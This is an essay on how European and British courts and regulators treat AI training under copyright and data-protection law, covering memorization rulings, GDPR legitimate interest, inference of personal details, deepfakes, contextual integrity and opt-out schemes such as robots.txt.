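Judge Alsup could assume that Anthropic's models held compressed copies of books and still rule that training them was fair use. German and British law have no exception that broad, so it matters more there whether a trained model contains copies of its training data. Two courts ruled on this a week apart in November 2025. A Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, while a London court held that an image generator did not contain copies of photographs.

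### Song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, which licenses music for German songwriters, sued two OpenAI companies, alleging that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o without a licence on the lyrics of nine well-known songs, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. The songs included Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA presented evidence that simple questions were enough to get large parts of the lyrics back word for word. Famous lyrics are short and fans post them widely, so it isn't surprising that the models had memorized them.

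The law firm CMS reports that the Munich court thought it irrelevant that the lyrics existed in the models only as probability values spread over many parameters. It was enough that the models could output the lyrics in recognisable form. This is very close to computer scientists' definition of memorization, and the evidence was similar to theirs. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes a finding that the probabilities of the tokens in the lyrics were "often close to 100%".

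OpenAI relied on the text and data mining (TDM) exception in a 2019 European directive, which lets a developer copy works it can lawfully access for automated analysis, unless the rightholder has objected. As Conventus Law explains the judgment, the exception can apply to generative AI, and it covers the copies that analysis requires, such as those made when converting files or backing them up. It doesn't cover lyrics that remain in the finished model, because by then they are no longer used for analysis.

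Commentators disagree about what this means for training. According to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, the court held that the exception doesn't cover the training process itself. According to Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), the exception does cover training, as long as it doesn't lead to memorization. Open Future's reading fits the court's reasoning better, since the judges objected to the memorized material left in the model and not to the analysis. But on that reading a developer can't be sure it has complied until it has tested the finished model, which raises the problem of timing again.

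*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on IPKat, objects that memorization is an unintentional error, which the exception should tolerate unless economic evidence shows that it harms authors unreasonably. Calling it an error is too generous, since training rewards memorization and developers now know which texts are most likely to be memorized. Asking for evidence of harm is fairer, since few people will stop buying Grönemeyer's albums because a chatbot can recite his lyrics. But it assumes that the lyricists can complain only about lost money.

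The court ordered OpenAI to pay damages, give GEMA information, and stop reproducing the lyrics or storing them on infrastructure in Germany. HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

### Photographs in London

Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI for scraping millions of its photographs to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial it dropped its complaint about the training, because, as Tobitt (2025) reported, it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. Getty was left with an argument about bringing the finished model into the country:

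1. Anyone who imports or distributes an "infringing copy" of a work infringes copyright.
2. An imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright.
3. Making Stable Diffusion there would have done so, because training requires copying the photographs.
4. So the model is an infringing copy, even if it doesn't contain a single photograph.

Justice Joanna Smith accepted that a model can be an "article" even though it is intangible. But she held that an infringing copy must be a copy, and found that "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025).

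I think she was right to reject Getty's reading. Suppose a student abroad illegally photocopies a shelf of crime novels, learns from them how plots work, and writes his own novel. If illegal copying along the way were enough, a shop that imported his novel might be dealing in infringing copies of all the others. Getty could say that the student's mind comes between the photocopies and his novel, whereas a program turns the photographs directly into weights. That difference is real, but it doesn't make the weights a copy.

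There was little evidence that Stable Diffusion reproduced its training images. Some versions had drawn Getty's watermarks on new pictures, and Getty won a narrow trade mark claim over these. The watermarks are hard to classify as either general patterns or particular items. A program trained to find what pictures have in common will pick up the watermark because it appears on so many photographs, but the mark belongs to one company.

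Getty got permission to appeal in December 2025. Smith refused Stability permission to appeal on the trade marks, according to IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) reported that the Court of Appeal would hear Getty's case in the week of 9 November 2026.

### How far the two rulings conflict

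The rulings are easier to reconcile than they look. Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that Getty never claimed that Stable Diffusion stored copies of its pictures, so Smith did not have to weigh evidence like GEMA's. The Munich judges found copies because the models could return the lyrics, and they would have had little reason to find any in a model that returned nothing. An English judge who saw a Llama model write out a Harry Potter book from its first few words could find that this model is a copy without contradicting Smith.

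Her finding is too strong as a description of image generators in general, since researchers have extracted a few near-identical training pictures from them. It is probably true for nearly all of Getty's photographs.

Neither court could rule on the copying that everyone agrees takes place before training. OpenAI had prepared its data in the United States, and GEMA's claim didn't cover that work. Getty had no proof of training in Britain. That left both courts with only the question of what was inside the model. Even a win for Getty might change little. Taylor Wessing (2026) expects that it would cover the version of Stable Diffusion that people in Britain download, but probably not the version they use through a website, which runs on servers abroad.

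A photographer would find this hard to accept as an account of what Stability owes her. Stability copied the same pictures for the same purpose, regardless of which version of the model a customer uses or where the computers were. Whether the weights are a copy is a sensible legal question, but courts have had to rely on it partly because each country's copyright law applies only within its borders, and those borders have no bearing on whether Stability should have asked for her permission.

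### Dolphins in Lake Balaton

The EU's Court of Justice received its first generative AI case from a Hungarian court. The case concerns Like Company, which runs local news websites and depends on advertising revenue. In July 2023, one of its sites reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. Someone later asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, to summarize the article. Gemini described criticism of the plan and a special pool on the Tihany peninsula, 25 metres by 15 and 5 metres deep. According to Rijo (2026), *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, the article mentioned neither the pool nor the critics.

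Like Company sued under a newer right that lets press publishers in the EU control online uses of their publications, rather than under copyright in the article. It complained about both Gemini's answers and the training of the models behind Gemini. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar proposed a ruling to the Court on 3 November 2026. His proposal doesn't bind the judges, who had not ruled by the start of December.

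Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles, and training isn't an "online use" of a press publication in any case. He gave his views anyway, but warned in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that some were provisional.

Szpunar thinks that training a language model on protected works involves reproducing them. He considered training together with the stages before it, and the trained model separately. On this view, a developer can't answer an author just by saying that its model learned, because the learning required copies, and those copies need an exception. He thinks the TDM exception generally covers them. The directive defines mining as automated analysis that generates information including "patterns, trends and correlations", which is close to how developers describe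 what their models learn.

Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that the exception does not let developers collect from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries. This limit is closer to Alsup's view of piracy than to Chhabria's, and would have excluded the collections that Anthropic and Meta downloaded. Exceptions in European copyright law must also pass a three-step test: they must cover only special cases, not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and not unreasonably harm its owner's interests. Szpunar thinks that training passes, whereas Chhabria, applying American law, thought that market dilution would defeat most developers.

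### Retrieving an article and learning from it

Szpunar was tougher on Gemini's answers about the news, which it generates from articles it looks up at that moment (retrieval-augmented generation). The Court of Justice of the EU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), describes two ways this may infringe the publisher's right. The chatbot may access the article unlawfully, for instance by getting round a paywall, or its answer may reuse the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original. The provider is responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model, or if it hasn't taken credible and effective measures against them.

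Copyright still doesn't protect facts. If Gemini had answered that a singer called Kozsó hopes to bring freshwater dolphins to Lake Balaton, the site that published the story would have had no claim, even though many readers would have been satisfied with the answer and never visited the site, which would have lost advertising money. The site might well have had a claim if Gemini had retold the article paragraph by paragraph, keeping its order and turns of phrase and changing only a few words to synonyms, since paraphrasing alone doesn't protect the provider. Szpunar thought that Gemini's actual answer probably didn't infringe.

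So he doesn't draw the line between systems that retrieve and systems that learn, since a chatbot can retrieve an article and reproduce nothing protected. But retrieval still matters to consent, because it removes most of the practical excuses for not asking. Google can record which article Gemini used and when. It could credit the publisher, pay for each use, and stop using the site the day the publisher withdrew consent. A developer can't reliably do any of this for a novel used in training, because its influence is spread across billions of weights. This doesn't show that permission is required, since nobody needs a newspaper's permission to tell a friend what it reported. But if publishers do have a claim, a provider that retrieves their articles can't argue that respecting it is impossible.

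Google also argued that publishers who put articles online for free implicitly agree to chatbots using them. OpenAI had made much the same argument about lyrics in Munich and lost. Szpunar rejected Google's argument. Two weeks later, in an opinion on a Belgian law, he wrote that a service that reuses an article already online performs a separate act, which falls within the publisher's exclusive right, and that publishers must remain free to refuse. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026) adds that publishers must also be able to allow the use for free.

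Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 assumptions about markets in the *Like Company* opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central one is that publishers can bargain, which no competition authority has found. A small site that depends on traffic may have a right to refuse Google but not dare to use it.

### Who has to speak first

The obscure novelist does better under Szpunar's opinion than under the American fair use rulings, even if no model can reproduce a line of her book. If he is right, the developer copied her book and needs the exception, which isn't available once she has objected. She doesn't have to prove that the model reproduces anything or that she lost a sale. Under the Munich court's reasoning, the famous novelist, whose book the model does contain, can insist on a licence even if she never objected. In Europe, then,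 an author may be able to refuse whether a model learns from her book or reproduces it. The difference determines whether she has to object first or the developer has to get a licence first.

This is a defensible way to treat a weaker claim and a stronger one, but it isn't a system of consent, because an author who has never heard of the exception hasn't agreed to anything by staying silent. The developer is allowed to go ahead because legislators decided that mining was useful enough to permit. A ruling against Google wouldn't necessarily help the author. *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* (2026) warns that a rash decision could push Europe into buying licensed AI services from foreign multinationals without settling creators' consent or their share of the money.

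All of these tests also look for an author's expression, but some complaints are about false attribution. GEMA argued that ChatGPT had wronged the songwriters by attributing altered lyrics to them, and the Munich court dismissed that claim. Gemini attributed a pool and a controversy to a news site that had reported neither, and the more a chatbot invents, the less it reproduces. Kant would have thought it a serious matter to attribute words to an author who never wrote them. Westkamp, in the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, thinks it almost impossible under the EU's AI Act to develop rights against AI from such personal interests. These interests matter most to a private person, who would care far more about a chatbot inventing details of her illness than about it copying her sentences.

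## Personal data: when a model reveals, infers or depicts a person

Copyright protects the words someone uses to state a fact, but anyone may use the fact itself. The private person who posted about her illness needs the fact protected. If a chatbot told her employer about her diagnosis, it would not help her that the chatbot had used none of her sentences.

An author usually complains that somebody has used or repeated her work, but a data subject, the person a piece of personal data is about, may have made nothing. Suppose a woman never posted about her illness, but her sister did. The sister holds the copyright in the post and could license it to a developer, but she has no right to give away the diagnosis. The woman cares who knows about her illness, what they conclude from it and how they portray her to others. Someone could harm any of these interests without repeating the post.

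### Consent and legitimate interest

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Anyone who collects, stores or trains on such information needs a legal ground for doing so.

One legal ground for processing personal data is consent, which a person gives for a particular purpose and can withdraw at any time. After that, a company can't simply continue under a different ground, as Herbold, Valerius and colleagues (2024) point out in *Legal Aspects for Software Developers Interested in Generative AI Applications*. That gives developers a reason not to rely on consent.

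Developers often rely on legitimate interest instead. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which the national regulators sit, describes the test in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024):

1. The company's interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Building a chatbot can qualify.
2. The company must need the data, which it doesn't if a less intrusive method would work as well.
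3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not override the company's interest.

People can object, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. The Board lists keeping control over one's own data among the interests that count in the third step, including while the model is still in development. A developer that trains on forum posts therefore needs a justification even if its model never repeats one of them.

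Legitimate interest lets a company use personal data without the person's agreement, so it isn't a weak form of consent. It is closer to O'Neil's view that important research can outweigh a weak right, except that the company does the weighing first and a regulator may check it later.

### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, so a developer benefits greatly if its finished model counts as anonymous. People then couldn't use the GDPR to demand that the developer erase information about them from the model's weights.

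The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the chance that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set is insignificant. The chance that a user's questions would bring out such data, intentionally or not, must also be insignificant. Both conditions must hold for every person in the data, allowing for any means people are reasonably likely to use. Suppose a developer trains on posts by ten million people, and an attacker could realistically recover the telephone numbers of a thousand of them. The model wouldn't be anonymous, even though the other 99.99% of people were safe.

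Whether a model counts as anonymous can also depend on who has access to it. The Board expects regulators to consider more kinds of attack on a public model than on one that only a company's employees can use, so publishing a model's weights may change its legal status. Some models can't count as anonymous, such as the Board's example of a model trained further on one person's recordings to mimic that person's voice.

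Five months earlier, Hamburg's data protection commissioner had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in HmbBfDI's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), which held that language models store no personal data and that people's rights extend only to a system's inputs and outputs. The commissioner's example was the name Mia Müller, which a language model handles as the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which is about her. The model's weights record how fragments tend to follow one another, so "Mü" leads to "ller" in some contexts and to "he" in others, making "Mühe", the German word for effort.

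By that argument, a page about Mia Müller would contain no information about her, because no single letter on it is about her. As with a memorized novel, what matters is whether someone can recover the combination from the model.

The commissioner had a better argument about effort. The EU's Court of Justice treats information as personal only if someone could identify the person lawfully and without disproportionate effort. Extraction takes skill and money, and an attacker usually needs the original training data to tell a real detail from an invented one. This is a fair point about strangers, but a woman recognises her own address, and so does a former husband who has been looking for it. The commissioner also noted that an output may match the training data by coincidence. That is plausible for a common name but much less so for a ten-digit telephone number, which a random guess would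 match once in ten billion tries.

At a court hearing in Cologne in May 2025, the Hamburg data protection commissioner abandoned the view that language models contain no personal data, according to two attendees cited in *AI hot mess*, a law professor's critique of the case (Pesch, 2025). In July, Germany's federal data protection commissioner stated that models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim (BfDI, 2025).

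The two sides had always agreed on the main point for consent, that developers who train on personal data must comply with the GDPR. The Hamburg commissioner held this even in 2024. The EDPB accepts that if a developer trains unlawfully but the resulting model is truly anonymous, the earlier breach shouldn't affect later use of the model. Regulators thus use the difference between learning and memorizing to decide which rules apply to the finished model, not whether the developer needed a legal ground for taking the posts.

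Views also differ on who has to prove what. The EDPB wants developers to document that personal data can't be obtained from their models. Herbold and colleagues think that someone who wants her data erased from a model must show that the model memorized it and could reveal it. Few people who want to keep an illness private will put in the time to try to make a chatbot disclose it.

### Facebook posts in Cologne

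In April 2025, Meta announced that it would train its models on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in Europe. A German consumer organization asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to block the plan. The court refused on 23 May, and Meta began the training four days later.

According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in building an AI product and that alternatives such as synthetic data wouldn't have worked as well. They gave weight to Meta's safeguards of removing names and telephone numbers, using only public posts, and letting users object before training started. Since anyone could already read the posts, the judges thought it less serious if a model later reproduced them. They also held that users could have expected AI training from 26 June 2024, when Facebook told them about its plans.

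That date doesn't help with a post from 2012. Even for newer posts, the EDPB had warned that people don't necessarily expect a use just because a company's privacy policy mentions it. Pesch describes Meta's notice as a cryptic email, and says the option to object was so hard to find that content creators and news outlets published step-by-step guides.

The GDPR gives information about health extra protection and generally bans its processing. One exception covers information that people have clearly made public themselves, and heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports that the judges applied it to anyone who writes about their own illness in a public post. The judges thought, though they weren't entirely sure, that the ban would cover information about somebody else only once that person asked for its removal.

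On this reasoning, protection for the woman whose sister wrote about her illness depends on her making a request to Meta. She would first have to find the post and learn that Meta was training on it. Pesch points out that Meta had no procedure for objecting to what other people's accounts contain, and that Meta warned objectors in its notice that it might still use information about them in other people's posts.

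Pesch also objects that the GDPR doesn't allow companies to use health data on the ground of legitimate interest, and that the judges assessed the risks without considering what Meta's models are for. In emergency proceedings like this one, German judges make only a quick review. A second emergency application, in Schleswig-Holstein, failed in August 2025 because the judges thought the applicants had waited too long.

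### A change that is not yet law

On 21 October 2026, the EU's governments agreed their position on a package of changes to the data rules (Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026)). It includes a new Article 88bis, which would let companies use personal data to develop and run AI on the ground of legitimate interest, without consent. As late as April the same governments had opposed such a clause, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. They can't start negotiating the final text until the European Parliament has its own position, expected in February 2027 according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The existing GDPR applies in the meantime.

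Privacy campaigner Max Schrems calls the clause a "digital expropriation of Europeans" in *AI*, a statement from noyb, the group he founded. He says it would let companies automatically assume that their interest prevails, even over people who have never been their customers. KIberblick gives a milder reading, in which the clause writes into law what developers already do on disputed authority. If Schrems is right, the third step of the test, where a person's interests might prevail, would have very little effect.

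The governments did reject a different proposal, which would have narrowed the definition of personal data, and kept the existing definition, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The EDPB's reasoning about anonymous models depends on what counts as personal data, so it still stands.

### An address and an invented conviction

The distinction between learning and reproducing works best in the case of GPT-2, which printed a stranger's address and telephone number. For someone who only wants to keep her address private, it is enough that a model hasn't memorized it.

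The developer also has the least excuse in this case. The EDPB suggests replacing names and email addresses in the training data with fake ones, which is especially suitable when the true details don't matter to the purpose. A language model can learn how people write email addresses just as well from invented ones, so a developer that leaves the real ones in risks other people's safety for almost no benefit.

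But a model that has memorized nothing can still harm a person by making things up. Herbold and colleagues mention an Australian mayor who fought ChatGPT's false description of him as a criminal in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. Pesch argues that anyone who worries about models leaking personal data should worry even more about such fabrications, because the GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate. An assurance that the model wasn't repeating its training data would not have helped the mayor, because the harm came from what it had made up.

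### Working out what someone never said

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models could infer personal details from ordinary comments. They collected 520 Reddit profiles, had people label details such as age, sex, location and income, and gave the comments to several models. The best, GPT-4, matched the labels about 85% of the time with its first guess and about 95% within three guesses. In one example, a writer who never names their city complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", an unusual manoeuvre that drivers associate with Melbourne.

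The labels were other people's judgements, so the figures measure how well the models matched human readers, not how often they were right about the writers. Careful human readers could make the same inferences, but the models made them 240 times as fast and at about a hundredth of the cost. That difference matters for the same reason Brauneis thinks the scale of training matters. Strangers could always have searched a person's comments for clues, but it was rarely worth the effort.

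Removing names and places from the comments with a commercial tool didn't reliably prevent the guesses. In 2024, some of the same researchers found that models could also infer details about people, with up to 77.6% accuracy, from photographs they had posted but didn't appear in. More capable models did better. The same ability can protect people, and the researchers have used a language model to find and rewrite the clues in a text.

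An inference can also cause harm when it is wrong. Suppose an insurer uses a model to search the posts of 10,000 applicants for signs of an illness that 100 of them have. The model correctly flags 90% of those who have it and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It therefore flags 90 people who are ill and 495 who are healthy, so about 85% of the people it flags are healthy. The insurer may charge them more because they wrote about feeling tired, and they may never find out why.

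None of this requires the model to have seen the person's writing in training. The insurer supplies her posts, and the model applies what it learned from thousands of other people to them. Like Dwork and Roth's smoker, she would gain nothing by keeping her posts out of the training data. The EDPB's test for anonymity doesn't protect her either, because it covers only people whose data the developer used in training. A model could pass the test and still be very good at guessing other people's health.

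### Making a real person speak

In January 2024, a recording spread online in which the principal of a high school near Baltimore seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. He went on leave and received threats. Police concluded that the recording was fake and charged the school's athletic director with using AI to make it. The principal had never said those words, so there was no recording of them to copy.

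Kant objected to unauthorized printing because it makes an author answer for a speech he didn't authorize. The fake recording does this to the principal much more directly than a pirated book does to its author, even though it reproduces nothing. Anyone who uses Kant's reason to draw the moral line at copying must also object to some systems that don't copy.

A person can have such a complaint even against a developer that never used her data. OpenAI asked the actor Scarlett Johansson to license her voice for ChatGPT in 2023, and she declined. The following May it presented a voice that she thought was strikingly like her own. OpenAI replied that it had recorded a different actor and hadn't meant to imitate Johansson, and it suspended the voice. If OpenAI's account is true, refusing to let anyone train on her films would not have prevented the resemblance. Her complaint depends on whether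 OpenAI encouraged listeners to think of her, since the other actor is entitled to use her own voice.

Some lawmakers have decided that the makers of image tools share the blame for how people use them. "Nudifier" apps turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude image. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a June press release, reports that members voted to ban these apps. The fake isn't a copy of a real nude photograph of the person, and the maker could have trained the model without any pictures of her.

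### Whether the wrong lies with the user

A developer could reply that training a model is only learning and does nothing to anybody. On this view, the people who use the model do the wrong, as when the athletic director wronged the principal or when an insurer wrongs applicants by guessing at their illnesses. The 2024 Hamburg paper gave this reply a legal form by applying people's rights only to inputs and outputs.

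Much of this is right. A detective who learned his trade by watching strangers on trains wrongs the people he later spies on, not the strangers. Likewise, the principal's complaint is against whoever made him appear to say those things, not against a developer who trained on voices without asking. Consent to training would neither waive that complaint nor protect him from the fake.

But a company that runs a chatbot is also involved after training, because it answers the insurer's questions about each applicant and can refuse to. It knows that its chatbot can answer them, while the detective's teacher may not know that the detective can.

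The EDPB's approach also makes it hard to separate training from what comes later. When regulators weigh a developer's interest against other people's, they may consider what the model is likely to do, including making deepfakes, and whether the developer has taken steps to prevent it. A developer that builds a voice model with no safeguards against impersonation therefore has a weaker justification for having collected the recordings. On this view, harmful outputs affect whether the developer was justified in taking the data without consent, even though they don't turn learning into copying.

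The people in the training data might have a complaint of their own. Suppose members of a patients' forum describe their early symptoms, and a model learns from them to spot the illness in strangers. The model exposes none of the members, but many would hate to have helped an insurer turn away people like them. Their objection is a good reason to refuse if they have a right to refuse, but it doesn't show that they have one. Similarly, a chemistry teacher who despises a company has no right to forbid his former pupils to work there.

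### The norms of the place where people shared

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of its social setting, not on whether it is secret or public. She calls this contextual integrity, and set it out in a 2004 article and then in *Privacy in Context* (2010). A doctor may share a patient's symptoms with a specialist, for example, but not with the patient's employer. A full description of a flow includes whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it passes. Changing any of these can break the norms, even if the information stays the same.

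The private person's posts about her illness show how much training can change:

| | On the forum | In a training collection |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The woman herself | A web crawler |
| Recipient | Other patients and passing visitors | A developer's staff and programs |
| Kind of information | Symptoms, treatment, worries | The same |
| Terms | She hopes for advice and sympathy | She gets no notice and no reply |

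The Cologne judges reasoned that anyone could already read public posts. On Nissenbaum's view, this matters little, because people may intend a post for a few readers even when everyone can see it. The EDPB's position is closer to hers, since it tells regulators to consider the website where people shared their data, its privacy settings, and those people's relationship with the company.

The developer's employees can open the files of collected posts, and so can anyone who steals them. This answers an objection Bracha might make, that no information reaches anyone when only a program processes the posts, just as nobody reads the poem on the dark side of the Moon. A model that learns from the posts without reproducing them prevents a further flow of information from the developer to its users, but it doesn't undo the flow from the forum to the developer.

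Nissenbaum holds that breaking an established norm counts against a new practice, but that one must also ask whether the practice serves the purposes of the setting. If medical researchers study the forum's posts to find a drug's side effects, they too change who receives the posts, but the research may help patients understand their illness, which is why they came to the forum. A general-purpose chatbot has a weaker connection to the forum. The EDPB notes that mass collection can make people feel watched and lead them to censor themselves. If patients stop describing embarrassing symptoms, the forum becomes less useful to all of them, and this can happen before a model produces any output.

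A weakness of the account is that norms change, and companies can help change them. If a platform announces often enough that it trains on everything, its users will come to expect it, and the Cologne judges treated one announcement as enough to create that expectation. Nissenbaum can answer that a practice must serve the purposes of its setting, even if people have learned to put up with it. But then somebody must decide what a forum is for, and its owner, its members and a developer may well disagree.

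The account also fits some harms better than others. It explains why the software author had a complaint when GPT-2 printed his contact details, even though he had put them online himself. It can explain why the Melbourne driver might feel exposed, since he told his readers about a junction and they learned where he lives. But it explains little about the harm to the principal, because what reached the public about him was false, and no real information about him went anywhere it shouldn't have.

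Consent is only one of the conditions that can make sharing information appropriate. A doctor may have to report an infectious disease whether or not the patient agrees, so contextual integrity doesn't imply that a developer must always ask for consent. It also doesn't imply that consent from the wrong person is enough. If the sister ticked a box allowing AI training on everything she posts, the developer would have the sister's consent, but the woman told her about the illness on the understanding that it would stay in the family.

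## Opt-out schemes and surveys of the people whose data is used

Few people whose work or posts are used to train a model are offered a direct choice. European rules on copyright and personal data often let a developer use data unless someone objects in time and in a form the developer will notice. Elsewhere, many developers let website owners refuse, though mostly voluntarily. Whether silence counts as consent under an opt-out scheme depends a good deal on what happens to people who try to refuse.

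### How a refusal travels

Suppose the obscure novelist has put two chapters of her novel on her website and doesn't want any developer to train on them. Her simplest tool is robots.txt, a text file that website owners have used since 1994 to tell crawlers which pages not to visit. She lists the crawlers she wants to block, such as GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, and adds an instruction not to visit any page on the site. A crawler that follows the protocol reads this file first and then skips the site, but nothing forces a crawler to follow it.

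A website owner who wants to opt out of AI training has to know the names of the crawlers that collect the data. OpenAI and Anthropic now use separate crawlers for collecting training data, building search indexes and fetching pages that users ask about, so she can block GPTBot and still appear in OpenAI's search results. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) points out that she can block a crawler she has never heard of only by blocking every crawler, including those of ordinary search engines.

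An author's robots.txt file also applies only to her own site. If a reader posts one of her chapters on a forum, only the forum's file applies to that copy. *New York Times* text stayed in Fan and colleagues' data in the same way, through copies on other sites.

An author could attach her refusal to the work itself. The TDM Reservation Protocol, a format for refusals under the European text and data mining exception, lets her embed one in an e-book file. But copyright owners told the US Copyright Office that such information may be lost as a work moves from site to site, according to *A Thousand Times No* (Rendle, Archer and colleagues, 2025), the transcript of a panel of lawyers and industry representatives. A notice on the copyright page is harder to lose because it usually stays with the text, even in pirated copies. It still works only if developers heed it, and writers who sued Meta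 alleged that its engineers had filtered copyright lines out of the training data, as *Training AI on User-Generated Content*, a student note in the Texas Law Review, recounts.

A central registry would let a writer refuse once and have that refusal cover every copy of her chapter, because developers would check their collections against it. The registry would have to recognize the chapter even under a different title or in a different format. Two researchers who work with AI developers and creative businesses told the British government that they had not found a proven system of this kind anywhere in the world (Lees and Pavis, 2025, *Response to the Intellectual Property Office consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*).

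None of these methods affects data that developers already have. If a crawler collected her chapters in 2022, a line she adds to robots.txt in 2026 does not remove that copy, and the developer may still have it when training its next model.

### What European law requires of developers

In the European Union, a refusal can have legal force because the text and data mining exception doesn't cover works whose rightholders have expressly reserved them. For online material, the reservation should be machine-readable. Member states have implemented this differently. Lawenda (2026) notes in *Who sets the consent signal?* that Polish law also calls for metadata, while Slovak law doesn't specify a form.

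Courts disagree about whether an ordinary sentence in a website's terms is enough to opt out. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit group that builds image collections for AI training, over a picture it had copied from an agency's website. The agency's terms prohibited automated programs. A Hamburg court remarked in 2024 that such a sentence may count as machine-readable, but in 2025 the appeal court called the question disputed. Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing for September 2026 and had not ruled by October. In another case, an Amsterdam court found that a robots.txt file that excluded only certain AI crawlers was insufficient.

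The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect these reservations. Senftleben (2025), in *Win-Win*, points out that the duty applies wherever the training took place, and that a company that ignores it is not allowed to sell its system in the EU. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show how they meet the Act. Signatories promise to use crawlers that follow robots.txt and to respect other suitable opt-out signals.

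Nobody has settled which signals those are. The European Commission ran a consultation on the question from December 2025 to January 2026. It plans to publish a list of agreed formats and revise it at least every two years, CMS reports, but it had not published one by October 2026. Until it does, rightholders can expect the code's signatories to honour robots.txt but can't be sure they will honour other formats.

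The British government made a similar exception its preferred option in a consultation that ran from December 2024 to February 2025. In a progress statement in December 2025, it reported that 88% of those who answered through its online form wanted developers to need a licence in every case, while 3% supported the government's proposal. In March 2026 it said that the opt-out exception was no longer its preferred option.

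### Who refuses

Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, examined the websites behind three large collections of training text. Between April 2023 and April 2024, robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers grew from almost nothing to cover more than 5% of the text overall and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

Later studies went beyond the sites that developers value most. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) followed popular websites for two years. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) sampled companies backed by Y Combinator, an American investor in start-ups. Lawenda checked 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. The studies count slightly different things, so small differences between the rows mean little.

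| Websites | Measured | Share that refuse at least one AI crawler or AI training | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2,000 domains that supply the most training text | 2024 | 26.5% | Longpre and colleagues |
| A random sample of domains in the same collections | 2024 | 3.4% | Longpre and colleagues |
| Sites that stayed among the 5,000 most popular | 2024 | 12–14% | Liu and colleagues |
| Start-ups | October 2026 | 3.2% | Mehri and colleagues |
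| Czech sites | October 2026 | 3.82% | Lawenda |
| German sites | October 2026 | 0.70% | Lawenda |

Lawenda's figures are probably somewhat low, because the lists of sites came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that many developers train on. Sites that block its crawler rarely appear on these lists. In a random sample of all registered Slovak addresses, 4.30% of working sites refused, compared with 2.94% of those on the Slovak list.

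Most website owners haven't refused, and many of the recorded refusals weren't the owners' own decisions. Lawenda compared files across sites to work out who had written each refusal, and found that 78% of the Czech ones came from a platform's default setting. Nearly all of these came from Shoptet, which hosts online shops. Its default line allows search engines and refuses AI training, and about 60% of its Czech shops carry it. In archived copies of 25 shops' files, the line appeared in 23 of them between August and September 2026. It is hard to believe that so many shopkeepers made the same decision within a few weeks. Without the line, the Czech refusal rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%.

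Platforms that leave the choice to their customers get very different results. Squarespace, a website host, offers a setting against AI crawlers that is off by default, and only 0.19% of its sites in Lawenda's data use it. At IdoSell, a Polish shop platform, merchants have to act to let AI crawlers in, and about 95% of shops keep them out.

These platforms serve different customers, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of defaults alone. People who care more do use the settings more. Liu and colleagues collected the websites of 1,182 artists, and 17% of those on Squarespace had switched the refusal on. Most hadn't, even in a profession that feels strongly about the matter.

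### Whether crawlers obey

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, changed the robots.txt file on one busy university website every two weeks and recorded how bots reacted. The strictest version disallowed every page for nearly all bots. On average, 26% of requests complied with it, compared with 62% for a version containing only an instruction to slow down. The researchers conclude that relying on robots.txt is risky.

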